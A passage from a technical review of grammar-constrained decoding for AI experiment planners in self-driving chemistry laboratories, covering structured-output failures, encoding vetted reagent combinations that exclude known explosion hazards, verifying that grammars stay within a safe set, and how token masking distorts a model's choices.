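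Such rejections have been common with complicated schemas. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to extract data from 35 documents. With the schema only in the prompt, 107 of the 210 replies were valid. With the companies' structured outputs, the number fell to 77. Most of the drop came from a 31-field résumé schema, which all three companies rejected. It had produced 26 valid replies from the prompt alone. A schema for Yeow and colleagues' 25 ingredients would have almost as many fields but shallower nesting. A laboratory can check whether a service accepts its schema by sending one request.

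### Refusals and incomplete replies

Even in strict mode, the model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal does not have to match the schema. This could happen in chemistry, where prompts may mention toxic or explosive materials. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate part of the response. Anthropic sets the stop reason to "refusal" but still returns status code 200, which usually means success. A program that checks only the status code could pass the refusal on as a proposal.

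The schema itself can cause a refusal. Anthropic warns that the model may refuse if a field asks for its step-by-step reasoning, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. This affects experiment planners because prompts like the one MacKnight and colleagues used ask for reasoning along with each recommendation.

A reply can also reach the token limit before it is complete. Both companies flag these replies, and the safe course is to discard the text and ask again with a higher limit. Repairing the record by adding the missing brackets would be risky. If the last field is a volume of 4.75 mL and the reply stops after the 4, the repaired record would specify 4 mL. That is also an allowed volume on Yeow and colleagues' card, so a later check against the schema would not detect the mistake.

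### How often engines accept too much or too little

Geng and colleagues tested how four open-source engines and the services of OpenAI and Google actually behave, rather than relying on their documentation. They collected 9,558 real schemas, most of them from public GitHub repositories and the rest from sources such as function descriptions and software configuration files. For each schema, they recorded whether the engine accepted it and whether a model constrained by the engine then produced a valid record.

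OpenAI's service accepted few schemas but was reliable on those it did accept. Among medium-sized GitHub schemas, it accepted 13 percent and produced valid records for 12 percent. XGrammar, an open engine, accepted 79 percent and produced valid records for 52 percent. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's service ran its own model while the open engines ran Llama 3.2 1B, and some failures were timeouts.

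A valid record does not prove that the engine enforced the schema, because the model might have written the same record without help. Geng and colleagues therefore ran a second test without a model. They took records already labeled valid or invalid from the official JSON Schema test suite and fed them to each open engine token by token, to see whether it would allow them. The suite covers 43 groups of features, and the table gives the number of groups in which each kind of failure occurred at least once:

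| Engine | Could not process a schema | Blocked a valid record | Allowed an invalid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar rarely rejected a schema, but it allowed invalid records in 38 of the 43 groups. The suite deliberately includes rare features and edge cases, so these counts do not predict how often an ordinary schema would fail. On simpler tasks in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models produced valid records 79 to 93 percent of the time without constraints and 100 percent of the time with either XGrammar or Outlines.

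Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines* later found the same difference between XGrammar and LLGuidance. It compared both with dotjson, an engine sold by .txt, on 5,047 of the schemas, checking which tokens each engine allowed at 431,966 positions in sample records. Where the engines disagreed about a token, the test let an engine that had allowed it finish the record, then checked the result against the schema. If the record was valid, any engine that had blocked the token was too strict, and if it was invalid, the engine that had allowed the token was too permissive.

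XGrammar wrongly allowed about 3.4 million tokens and wrongly blocked about 91,000. LLGuidance wrongly allowed 429 and wrongly blocked about 1.5 million. Picard counted no errors of either kind for dotjson. These totals are not counts of faulty records, because one position can contribute thousands of wrong tokens. Picard works for .txt, whose team decided which disagreements to exclude as intentional design choices and excluded several million for each engine. The method also misses any error that all three engines share. Dotjson's perfect score should therefore be treated with caution, but the gap between the other two engines is too large to dismiss. XGrammar's perfect score in Li and colleagues' tests suggests that results also depend heavily on the version, settings and schemas.

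Blocking too much can make the model's answers worse. When Picard tested this on function calling with Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 78.2 percent without constraints, 75.3 percent with LLGuidance and 75.8 percent with XGrammar. But Geng and colleagues, using a different model, found small gains on three reasoning tasks. On one of them, school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1 percent to 83.8 percent with Guidance and 83.7 percent with XGrammar.

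A laboratory that runs an open engine can repeat the token-by-token test on its own schema. It can feed the engine a record with a temperature of 150, or with a base that is not on the list, and see where the engine blocks it. Commercial services do not expose their masks, so their customers can only prompt the model to break the rule. If the model writes 150, the service is not enforcing the limit, but if it keeps writing 80, the service may be enforcing the limit or the model may just be following the instructions.

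## From a list of vetted reagents to a set of vetted experiments

When a schema has separate lists, even a bug-free grammar engine permits every combination of their entries. A chemist who approves the entries one by one therefore also approves every combination, perhaps without noticing.

### From 48 combinations to 38

Suppose a laboratory lists these options for a reaction that needs a base:

- **Bases:** potassium carbonate, potassium phosphate, DBU (a strong organic base), sodium hydride
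- **Solvents:** toluene, tetrahydrofuran (THF), dimethylformamide (DMF), DMSO
- **Temperatures:** 25, 60 and 100 °C

The eleven entries look ordinary, and together they permit 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 experiments. Some of the 48 are dangerous.

Sodium hydride is dangerous in both DMSO and the similar solvent DMF. *Potential Explosion Hazards with Using DMSO and DMF in Chemical Reactions* (Yang, 2020) describes a test at the agricultural company Corteva, where chemists heated 4.55 grams of sodium hydride, mineral oil and DMSO in a sealed cell. The main decomposition began at 56.8 °C. It burst the cell, which had an average burst pressure of 14,500 psi (about 1,000 bar), and displaced the housing around it. In DMF, self-heating began at 76.1 °C. Excluding sodium hydride with either solvent at all three temperatures removes six combinations.

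At 100 °C, far above its boiling point, THF in an open vessel would boil off as flammable vapor. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* warns that optimization algorithms may suggest unsafe temperatures, and that large volumes of flammable solvent need protection from static electricity and flames. Excluding THF at 100 °C removes one combination for each of the four bases. The two rules do not overlap, so 38 combinations remain:

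| Solvent | Permitted bases | Permitted temperatures (°C) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene | All four | 25, 60, 100 | 12 |
| THF | All four | 25, 60 | 8 |
| DMF | All except sodium hydride | 25, 60, 100 | 9 |
| DMSO | All except sodium hydride | 25, 60, 100 | 9 |

Nobody has assessed the safety of the 38 entries left on this list after two known hazards were removed. One of the 38 is sodium hydride in THF at 60 °C. In *Enantioselective Synthesis of 2,2-Disubstituted Terminal Epoxides via Catalytic Asymmetric Corey-Chaykovsky Epoxidation*, chemists heated 50 millimoles of sodium hydride with a sulfur-containing salt in boiling THF. Hydrogen came off rapidly for several minutes and then stopped. About two hours later it started again, just as rapidly. The full amount would be about 1.2 liters of gas, and anyone who mistook the pause for the end of the reaction and sealed the flask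 would have created a pressure hazard. The three lists have no field for the salt, which is what the sodium hydride reacts with.

### Three ways to encode the 38

The simplest encoding gives each experiment a code, from "exp-01" to "exp-38", and lists all the codes in one enum. The laboratory's software looks up the recipe for the code the model writes. Chemists can check the lookup table row by row, and even a badly chosen code leads to one of the 38 vetted experiments.

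Another encoding splits the schema into branches, one per solvent. The JSON Schema keyword `anyOf` accepts a record that matches at least one of several alternatives. The alternative for THF would be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "solvent": {"type": "string", "enum": ["THF"]},
    "base": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["potassium carbonate", "potassium phosphate",
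               "DBU", "sodium hydride"]
    },
    "temperature_c": {"type": "string", "enum": ["25", "60"]}
  },
  "required": ["solvent", "base", "temperature_c"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The four branches permit 12 + 8 + 9 + 9 = 38 experiments and contain 29 listed values. DMF and DMSO have the same restrictions, so they can share a branch, which reduces the number of listed values to 23.

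Branches are easy to get subtly wrong. In *Enums in structured output*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tried to list two complete records in one enum, and the service rejected the schema. Another user's version, which worked with GPT-4o, put each record in its own field and allowed either field to be empty. That schema also permits replies with both fields filled or both empty, so it allows four outcomes instead of the two the first user wanted. A single field with two alternatives would have avoided this.

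The second user also wrote that a context-free grammar cannot make one value depend on another. In fact a finite automaton is enough, and this gives the third encoding, in which each field's options depend on the fields before it:

- experiment → other-base any-solvent, or sodium hydride limited-solvent
- other-base → potassium carbonate, potassium phosphate, or DBU
- any-solvent → THF low, or toluene full, or DMF full, or DMSO full
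- limited-solvent → THF low, or toluene full
- low → 25, or 60
- full → 25, 60, or 100

Once the model has written "sodium hydride", the mask blocks DMF and DMSO, and once the model has written "THF", the mask blocks 100. If each option counts as one symbol, the automaton needs six states and 15 transitions. If the solvent came first, it would need seven states and 20 transitions to describe the same 38 experiments.

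With only 38 experiments, any of these encodings works. The differences grow with the number of fields. For example, a reaction with three bases, four ligands, 16 starting materials and 24 additives needs 47 listed values if each field has its own list. Giving each combination its own identifier takes 4,608 values, several times what OpenAI accepts in a schema. Suppose that one base is incompatible with one additive. A branch for that base needs 1 + 4 + 16 + 23 = 44 values, and a branch for the other two bases needs 2 + 4 + 16 + 24 = 46. These 90 values permit exactly the 4,544 allowed combinations. But each further rule can split every existing branch, so in the worst case ten rules would need 1,024 branches.

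Dependent fields can also enforce a total. The card that Yeow and colleagues used limits the 12 powders to a total of 10 mg, in steps of 0.2 mg. The automaton only has to track the running total, which has 51 possible values. If the powders so far add up to 9.6 mg, the next one can weigh 0, 0.2 or 0.4 mg. Fewer than 600 states are enough to permit exactly the roughly 2.2 trillion acceptable powder mixtures. To keep sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid apart, the automaton must also track whether the first of them has been used, which at most doubles the number of states. JSON Schema has no keyword for the sum of several fields, so the laboratory would need an engine that accepts custom grammars.

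### What the names leave out

All three encodings can describe the 38 exactly, but a base, a solvent and a temperature do not fully specify an experiment. Several of the missing details can turn an acceptable record into a dangerous experiment. According to *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), the literature on self-driving laboratories treats safety as a property of how software, hardware, materials, people and procedures interact.

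Concentration is one factor that can change how dangerous a mixture is. Yang reports on two mixtures of sodium hydride and DMF. At 9.5 percent sodium hydride by weight, self-heating began at 76.1 °C and reached at most 7 °C per minute. At 24.6 percent, it began at 39.8 °C and reached 635 °C per minute, which leaves no time to intervene. A record that gives only names and a temperature would be identical for both mixtures.

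Scale matters because a reaction produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. A vessel ten times as wide and of the same shape holds 1,000 times as much material but has only 100 times the surface, so each gram has a tenth of the cooling area. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Specific solvent issues with the SNAr reaction* notes that many small experiments with sodium hydride in DMF pass without incident, although the mixture can run out of control and explode. According to *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization*, chemists often consider Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a common way of joining two carbon fragments, harmless at the bench, but at scale it can release enough heat for a runaway.

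The vessel affects both of the hazards above. A reactor built for pressure could hold THF at 100 °C, so the exclusion applied only to open vessels. With sodium hydride, a sealed vessel can be more dangerous than an open one. If 12 mg reacts completely, it gives about 12 mL of hydrogen at room temperature. The gas escapes from an open vial, but in a sealed vial with 4 mL of free space it adds about three atmospheres of pressure.

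An experiment can also become dangerous if equipment fails. Potassium carbonate in DMSO is among the 38, and Yang reports that a mixture of the two began to decompose at 257 °C, far above the list's maximum of 100 °C. That margin depends on the heater working properly. In *Safe Scale-Up of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Processes with Dimethyl Sulfoxide as the Solvent*, Wang, Richter and colleagues (2014) analyzed two reactions in which DMSO could decompose violently if the heating control failed or an outside source heated the vessel. They judged such a decomposition unlikely but severe.

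### The Syntax-to-Safety Gap

The order and speed of addition are missing from the record too. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, uses them to illustrate the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", its term for the fact that a command can have the correct form and still be dangerous when a robot carries it out. In the example, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst to the reactor all at once. A simulation predicts a jump to 300 °C, more than the cooling system can handle, so the software rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the software accepts. Slow addition gives the reactor time to remove the heat and keeps the amount of unreacted material small.

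Both commands could name the same catalyst, amount and starting temperature, so a grammar without a field for the addition rate could not distinguish them. The example explains the problem well but is little evidence of how common it is. The 300 °C figure comes from the simulation, and the description doesn't identify the reaction or its scale. *Safe-SDL* relies on other groups' benchmarks for evidence that language models make dangerous suggestions.

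The framework also defines a safe set, but its members are states of the laboratory, described by temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of material. Each limit j has a function h_j that is zero or positive when the state x respects the limit, and the safe set is the intersection of all of them:

S = {x : h_j(x) ≥ 0 for every j}

For a maximum temperature of 80 °C, the function could be h = 80 − T. An experiment is acceptable by this standard if the laboratory stays inside S throughout. Checking only the starting temperature would miss the jump to 300 °C.

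While an experiment runs, *Safe-SDL* keeps the state inside S with a control barrier function, a rule that restricts commands more tightly as the state approaches a limit. In a simple version, h may shrink no faster than γh, where γ is a constant. With the 80 °C limit and γ = 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C per minute at 60 °C and 0.1 °C per minute at 79 °C. If the planner's command would exceed the allowed heating rate, the controller replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the rule.

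This works only if the controls have enough influence over the state, as the framework assumes. Once the robot has added all the catalyst, no heater setting can remove it, and cooling may be too weak to stop the temperature rising. The laboratory therefore has to choose the right way to add the catalyst before the experiment starts. A grammar can help by allowing only "dropwise over 30 minutes", if chemists have vetted that procedure and the robot follows it.

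### Limits that fit a list and limits that need calculation

Any condition with a manageable number of acceptable values can become a field. If a laboratory allows two concentrations, two vessels and three ways of adding the base for each of the 38 experiments, it has 456 combinations to judge. Holding these conditions constant takes less work. A list approved only for open 2 mL vials, one concentration and one addition procedure still has 38 entries, and the laboratory's software can supply the fixed values without involving the model. Continuous quantities have to be divided into steps, as on Yeow and colleagues' card, which rules out the values in between.

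Some limits depend on a formula. A common question in process safety is how hot a mixture would get if the cooling failed in the middle of the intended reaction. Yang gives the standard estimate:

MTSR = T_p + ΔT_ad

T_p is the planned temperature, and ΔT_ad is the temperature rise if none of the reaction's heat escapes. ΔT_ad equals the heat released per gram divided by the mixture's heat capacity. The sum of T_p and ΔT_ad is the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, and it should stay well below the temperature at which a further, more violent reaction begins. If a reaction in DMF releases 100 joules per gram and the mixture's heat capacity is 2 joules per gram per °C, ΔT_ad is 50 °C, and an experiment planned at 25 °C could reach 75 °C. Yang's dilute mixture of sodium hydride and DMF began to heat itself at 76.1 °C, and the concentrated one at 39.8 °C. The exclusion rule therefore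 covers sodium hydride in DMF even at 25 °C.

If all the inputs are known beforehand, ordinary software can do this arithmetic for every entry and leave out those that fail, so the grammar does not have to. The same approach works for gas pressure in a sealed vial, or for a concentration that depends on a mass and a volume. The calculations for the 456 combinations would take a moment, though measuring the heat values they use could take weeks.

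Precalculation does not work if the answer depends on the state of the equipment when the experiment runs. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that keeps a virtual copy of the laboratory and simulates every block of commands before the robot runs it. In one test, an AI agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the command. A fixed list could have excluded that move, because those dimensions never change. But a list written in advance cannot show whether a well still holds enough liquid, whether someone has left a lid on a plate, or what earlier experiments have used up. The system can also enforce tables of incompatible chemicals, but all the case studies used dyes and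 water, so they provide little evidence of how well it would catch a chemical hazard.

### Checking that the grammar stays inside the safe set

Once a laboratory has a written description of its safe set, it can check whether every text the grammar permits is in that set. The grammar may omit some safe experiments, since this only reduces the laboratory's options.

For a small finite set, software can generate every text the grammar permits and look each one up. If a programmer had enclosed the three original lists in a schema and forgotten the exclusions, this check would print all ten stray combinations. Generating 30,000 reaction conditions takes a computer very little time. The trillions of powder mixtures on Yeow and colleagues' card would take far longer, but finite automata make it unnecessary to list them:

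1. Write the grammar as one automaton and the safe set as another, each with exactly one next state for every state and symbol. The safe-set automaton gets an extra "rejected" state for texts that have left the set.
2. Start both automata together and record their states as a pair.
3. Follow every symbol from every pair until no new pairs appear.
4. Look for a pair in which the grammar's automaton accepts and the safe set's does not. If there is one, the path to it spells an experiment that the grammar wrongly permits. If there is none, every permitted text is in the safe set.

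For the 48 combinations, the grammar's automaton has four states and the safe set's has seven, including the rejected state. The search therefore examines at most 28 pairs, and one of the errors it finds is "sodium hydride, DMF, 25". Two automata for the powder limit, with fewer than 600 states each, have fewer than 360,000 pairs, which a computer can check easily. The method works for every language that a finite automaton can describe (a regular language), including infinite ones. Its main weakness is that some short patterns become enormous automata when converted to the form that step 1 requires.

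A similar algorithm works if the grammar is context-free and the safe set is regular. If both are context-free, no algorithm can answer the question in every case, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm can solve it for every program. For any program, one can write a context-free grammar that permits every text except a complete record of that program running and stopping. If the program never stops, no such record exists and the grammar permits all texts. An algorithm for containment could therefore determine whether the program stops by testing whether the set of all texts lies inside that grammar's language.

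Laboratories can avoid this difficulty, because an experiment record with fixed fields and listed values does not need a context-free grammar. The problem is worse if the model writes robot programs in a general-purpose programming language. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for programs this general, a method that certifies only safe agents must fail to certify some safe ones. A laboratory can tolerate this, but it would still have to restrict the programs to get useful answers about most of them.

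All of these checks compare texts, which other software then turns into experiments. If "5" means 5 milligrams in the safe set but the robot's software reads it as 5 grams, the experiment will be wrong even though the containment proof is correct. The laboratory therefore also has to test the software that turns records into robot commands. For a few dozen entries, it can convert them all and read the results.

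### How people vet the entries

A mathematical proof can show that the grammar matches the approved list, but people have to decide what belongs on it. At two minutes per entry, reviewing the 38 experiments would take a little over an hour. The 4,608 combinations would take about 154 hours, and the 30,000 conditions in the cyanation campaign would take 1,000 hours. For larger sets, chemists have to rely on rules that cover many entries. They can base these rules on experience, heat measurements and databases of incompatible chemicals.

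The Chemical Safety Library is an open database of hazardous reactions that depends on chemists to report them. Durbin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Chemical Safety Library*, describe a project to extend it by searching the reactivity information on PubChem, a public database of chemicals, for more hazardous combinations. A combination missing from such a database may be harmless or just unreported. Stuart (2023) writes in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* that the gaps are hard to fill because laboratory work is often new and the papers chemists use to plan it describe the risks poorly.

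A simple warning about a pair of chemicals can also be too broad. According to Yang, almost any substance dissolved in DMSO lowers the temperature at which DMSO decomposes and makes the decomposition more severe. A rule that excluded every such pair would ban almost every use of DMSO. It is more useful to know how far the temperature falls. Mixtures with DMSO began to decompose at 257 °C with potassium carbonate, 235 °C with a sodium hydroxide solution and 56.8 °C with sodium hydride, though part of the difference arises because the chemists used a more sensitive instrument for sodium hydride.

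These temperatures come from calorimetry, the measurement of heat. A differential scanning calorimeter heats a few milligrams of a sample and records the heat it absorbs or releases. An accelerating rate calorimeter tracks how a few grams heat themselves while little heat escapes. Chemists then apply screening rules to the results to predict whether a material could explode, but the rules do not always agree. *Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol as an Air-Stable, Odorless Intermediate* reports tests of a dinitrobenzoate salt that raised no concern under a rule developed by Yoshida, but a more conservative rule from the drug company Pfizer flagged it as possibly sensitive to shock. Whether the salt would enter a vetted list depends on which rule the laboratory uses.

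Each measurement also covers only one mixture. Chemists can save work by testing the hottest and most concentrated version of an experiment and assuming that milder versions are safer. This assumption is often correct, but it can fail for reactions that start late. At a lower temperature, a reagent may accumulate without reacting and then react all at once. A mixture that seems inactive may still react, like the sodium hydride that stopped releasing hydrogen for about two hours.

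Expert review also has weaknesses. *Explosion Hazards of Sodium Hydride with Polar Aprotic Solvents* (Sheng and Yang, 2020) traces warnings about sodium hydride in DMF, DMSO and a related solvent to the 1960s, but finds that four major organic chemistry journals still publish more than 120 papers a year that use these mixtures. The chemists who wrote and reviewed those papers were presumably qualified to vet a reagent list. Training material such as the University of Iowa's *Safety Minute* (2023) does pass on the warning, presenting the Corteva test results with papers on better alternatives. The pattern is old. *Chemical Safety Ecosystem of the American Chemical Society* (2026) quotes an early advocate for the society's safety committee, founded in 1963, on serious injuries to fully qualified chemists that existing knowledge could have prevented.

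Experience is a poor guide to rare accidents. Suppose a mixture runs out of control once in 1,000 experiments. A chemist who has used it 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never having seen this, and may recommend it for the list in good faith. A robot that runs it 3,000 times has about a 95 percent chance of at least one accident. Experiments therefore need stricter vetting for a robot than for the same chemist working at the bench.

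In current systems, the limits that software enforces may not cover chemical hazards at all. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent choose which samples to measure on a real instrument, after a researcher had approved the measurement method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted samples. Liu and colleagues describe these checks as "operational rather than chemical". The agent could not create a dangerous mixture because chemists had reviewed the design and people had prepared the 28 samples. For future versions, they suggest adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent released in June 2026, to assess hazards before people approve the limits. A mistake by that agent could still put a dangerous experiment on the list, so its assessment would need the same scrutiny as a database or an expert's opinion.

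Their campaign also shows how an approved limit can change without a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured, which required raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The extra measurements did no harm, but if someone edited a list of experiments in the same way, the grammar would permit the new entry along with the vetted ones. A laboratory can guard against this by having the decoder load only a version of the list that reviewers have signed, and by repeating the containment check whenever the file changes.

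## How the constraint changes which permitted option the model picks

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted options only when each option is a single token. When names are longer, the mask applies several times within one name, and an option to which the unmasked model assigns a low probability can become the most frequent choice. The output still comes from the vetted list, so this distortion harms the quality of the experiments but not their safety.

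### Masking and conditioning

One way to restrict a model to a list is to keep its preferences among the listed options and discard everything else. Statisticians call this conditioning. If P(y) is again the unconstrained probability of a complete text y, and L the set of permitted texts, conditioning gives each text in L the probability

C(y) = P(y) / P(L)

where P(L) is the sum of P over all the texts in L. The divisor is the same for every text. If the model considers one listed option ten times as likely as another, that ratio survives.

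Grammar-constrained decoding rescales at every token instead. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t, after the earlier tokens of y. The probability of writing y under the mask is

M(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

This divisor differs from text to text. Where the mask blocks tokens that hold most of the model's probability, the Z values are small and M(y) can be far larger than C(y).

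*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking can distort a model's preferences in this way. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which a model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so conditioning gives each permitted string a probability of 1/17. The mask allows either digit in first place, so the model starts with 0 half the time. After a first 0, the mask allows only zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2. The other 16 strings get 1/32 each.

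The same thing can happen with reagents. Suppose the list permits only sodium hydride and potassium carbonate. Without a mask, the model writes "potassium carbonate" 40 percent of the time and starts with "sodium" the other 60 percent. After "sodium", it writes "hydride" 5 percent of the time and "carbonate" 95 percent of the time, and sodium carbonate is not on the list.

| Base | Unconstrained | Conditioned | Masked |
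|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium carbonate (not on the list) | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Sodium hydride | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| Potassium carbonate | 40% | 93% | 40% |

Conditioning divides 3 and 40 percent by their sum, 43 percent, which gives about 7 and 93 percent. The mask blocks nothing at the first word, so the model still starts with "sodium" 60 percent of the time, and "hydride" is then the only word allowed. A model that would otherwise pick a mild carbonate base more than nine times out of ten now proposes a far more reactive base in most of its answers. With greedy decoding it would propose sodium hydride every time, because "sodium" is the more probable first word.

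If the model followed "sodium" with "hydride" only once in 10,000 times, masking would still give sodium hydride 60 percent, while conditioning would give it 0.015 percent. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, make this point with two-letter strings and add that the amplification compounds as texts get longer.

Real models, too, can be pushed from a blocked option to a permitted one with a similar name and a different purpose. *AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li et al., 2025) describes a model completing a line of code that needed the rank of a matrix, using the software library PyTorch. Without the mask, the model gave a probability of 57.44 percent to `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer offered, 19.21 percent to the same function under its current name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20 percent to a different function, `matrix_power`. With the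 mask, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70 percent and `linalg.matrix_rank` only to 20.12 percent, because the model usually began with "matrix_" and had to finish the name some other way when the mask then blocked "rank".

Masking and conditioning can give a permitted option probabilities that differ by at most the off-list probability, which is the share of the unconstrained model's probability that falls on proposals outside the permitted set. This is because both methods leave every permitted option with at least its original probability and differ only in how they distribute the off-list share. In the table, the off-list probability is 57 percent, and the two results for sodium hydride differ by 53 percentage points.

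A laboratory can estimate how much the mask changes the model's choices by sampling a thousand proposals without it, running none of them, and counting how many are off the list. If the count is 2, the mask shifts the probability of any option by at most about 0.2 percentage points. A prompt that lists the valid options may remove most of this shift. The laboratory has to check complete records, because each additional field is another chance for a proposal to leave the list.

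### Codes that take a single token

Another remedy is to give each option a code that the tokenizer treats as one token, such as A for sodium hydride and B for potassium carbonate. The model then chooses in a single step, so both options share the same Z and masking gives the same result as conditioning. The closing quotation mark adds a second step, but this hardly matters because the model will almost always close the field after writing a listed code.

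Giving each field its own codes does not help with rules that link fields. Suppose that, without the grammar, the model picks the code for sodium hydride 60 percent of the time, followed by DMF or DMSO as the solvent in 95 percent of those cases and THF in 5 percent. The rest of the time it picks potassium carbonate, always with a permitted solvent. If the grammar forbids sodium hydride in DMF and DMSO, only THF is left, and the model picks sodium hydride 60 percent of the time under the mask and 7 percent under conditioning, as in the table. A single code for each complete experiment avoids this, as long as the part that distinguishes the codes fits in one token.

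The codes may make the choice harder for the model. Its training texts refer to chemicals by name, so it can draw on them to interpret "sodium hydride", but to interpret "exp-17" it has to find the right row of a table in the prompt. A capable model will probably manage 38 rows, but a thousand similar rows leave much more room for mistakes. If the model picks the wrong row, its code will specify a different experiment from the one it selected. That experiment is also vetted, so no grammar check can detect the mistake.

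A laboratory can measure this effect by shuffling the codes and asking the same question again. The model should still pick the same chemicals. If it picks the same codes instead, it is not using the table correctly. It also helps to have the model write out the recipe in words before the code, so that software can discard proposals where the two disagree.

### Correcting the distortion

To turn masking into conditioning, the software has to multiply the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model, without the constraint, would continue from there to a permitted text. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance expected future grammaticality. In the example, it is 0.05 after "sodium" and 1 after "potassium", so the products are 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same 7 and 93 percent as conditioning.

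For a short list, the software can use the unmasked model to calculate the probability of every entry exactly, then pick one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If each record takes 20 tokens, this means processing 760 tokens for the 38 experiments in the earlier example and 600,000 for the 30,000 cyanation conditions, which is feasible between two batches of experiments. The laboratory needs access to the model's token probabilities for any text it chooses, which it has if it runs the model itself.

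Grammars for computer code permit far too many texts for this, so researchers have looked for approximations. Redrawing complete texts until one is permitted also gives the conditioned probabilities, but it is slow when permitted texts are rare. ASAp, a method introduced by Park, Wang and colleagues, starts by assuming that every continuation will turn out to be permitted. When a draw leaves the grammar, ASAp subtracts that text's probability from each step that led to it, then draws again. In the base example, one draw of sodium carbonate would reduce the probability of "sodium" from 60 to 3 percent, and the next draw would use the right probabilities.

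That works quickly because a single off-list name held all the unwanted probability. If the probability is spread over thousands of off-list texts, ASAp has to find them one by one. Melcer and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps most of the text after a failure instead of starting over. They tested it on a simulated model that writes three-letter strings, with 4 of the 27 strings permitted. Masking needed 1.7 model calls per output token. ASAp needed 3.6 and reproduced the conditioned probabilities. The compromise needed 2.1 and removed about 70 percent of the divergence from those probabilities that remained with masking.

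AdapTrack backtracks only when it detects that an earlier choice was probably wrong. For example, if the model has written "sodium" and the mask is about to block 95 percent of the probability for what comes next, AdapTrack calculates that "sodium" should have had a probability of 7 percent instead of 60. It therefore keeps the word with a probability of 7/60, or about 12 percent, and otherwise returns to the start and writes "potassium". As a result, "sodium" is the final choice in about 7 percent of runs.

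The gain was large when models knew an outdated name. Yongmin Li and colleagues collected 419 functions whose names had become longer in version 2 of TensorFlow, another software library. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B wrote the correct current name in 7.2 percent of cases without a constraint, 18.4 percent with masking and 54.9 percent with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real code files, the figures were 21.7, 35.6 and 49.3 percent. Backtracking takes extra time because the model has to rewrite the text it discards, but going back a short distance was enough on both sets.

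SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, uses a small statistical model to look ahead. They let the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask and recorded which satisfied the grammar. From these they trained the small model to estimate, at each step, the chance of ending with a permitted text. Training takes at most five minutes per grammar. SHIM only adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the mask already allows, so the output is still guaranteed to satisfy the grammar.

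They measured how far each method was from conditioning with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of C(y) × ln(C(y)/M(y)) over the permitted texts. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree. For the two bases in the table above it is 0.63. Averaged over 14 small grammars for logical formulas, the results were:

| Method | Divergence from conditioning | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
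| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, after up to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM's divergence was a fifth to a quarter of masking's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp did worse than masking on 11 of the 14 grammars because 100 samples were too few for it to converge. On one full SQL grammar, it took about 84 minutes to produce a single text. SHIM did less well on database queries, where plain masking was still the best method for one of the four. An experiment planner would be harder than these tests because its prompt changes after every batch of results, and a correction fitted to the old prompt may not suit the new one.

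*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model itself. The model writes texts under the mask and is rewarded for those to which an untrained copy assigns high probability and from which that copy can reconstruct the input, so people don't have to supply correct answers. The paper tests the method on three tasks with closed vocabularies, one of them with 16,120 permitted terms. With greedy decoding, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained ones, and writing an answer took no more computation. However, a laboratory would have to repeat the training each time its chemists revised the list, because that changes the grammar.

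None of these methods makes the model better at chemistry. Conditioning recovers the model's own relative probabilities for the listed options, and GrammarRL rewards outputs that a copy of the model rates as plausible. If the model favors poor experiments, faithful sampling will favor them too. For a laboratory with a few dozen vetted experiments, exact scoring or single-token codes are simpler than any of the methods designed for programming languages.

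### Whether a required format harms reasoning

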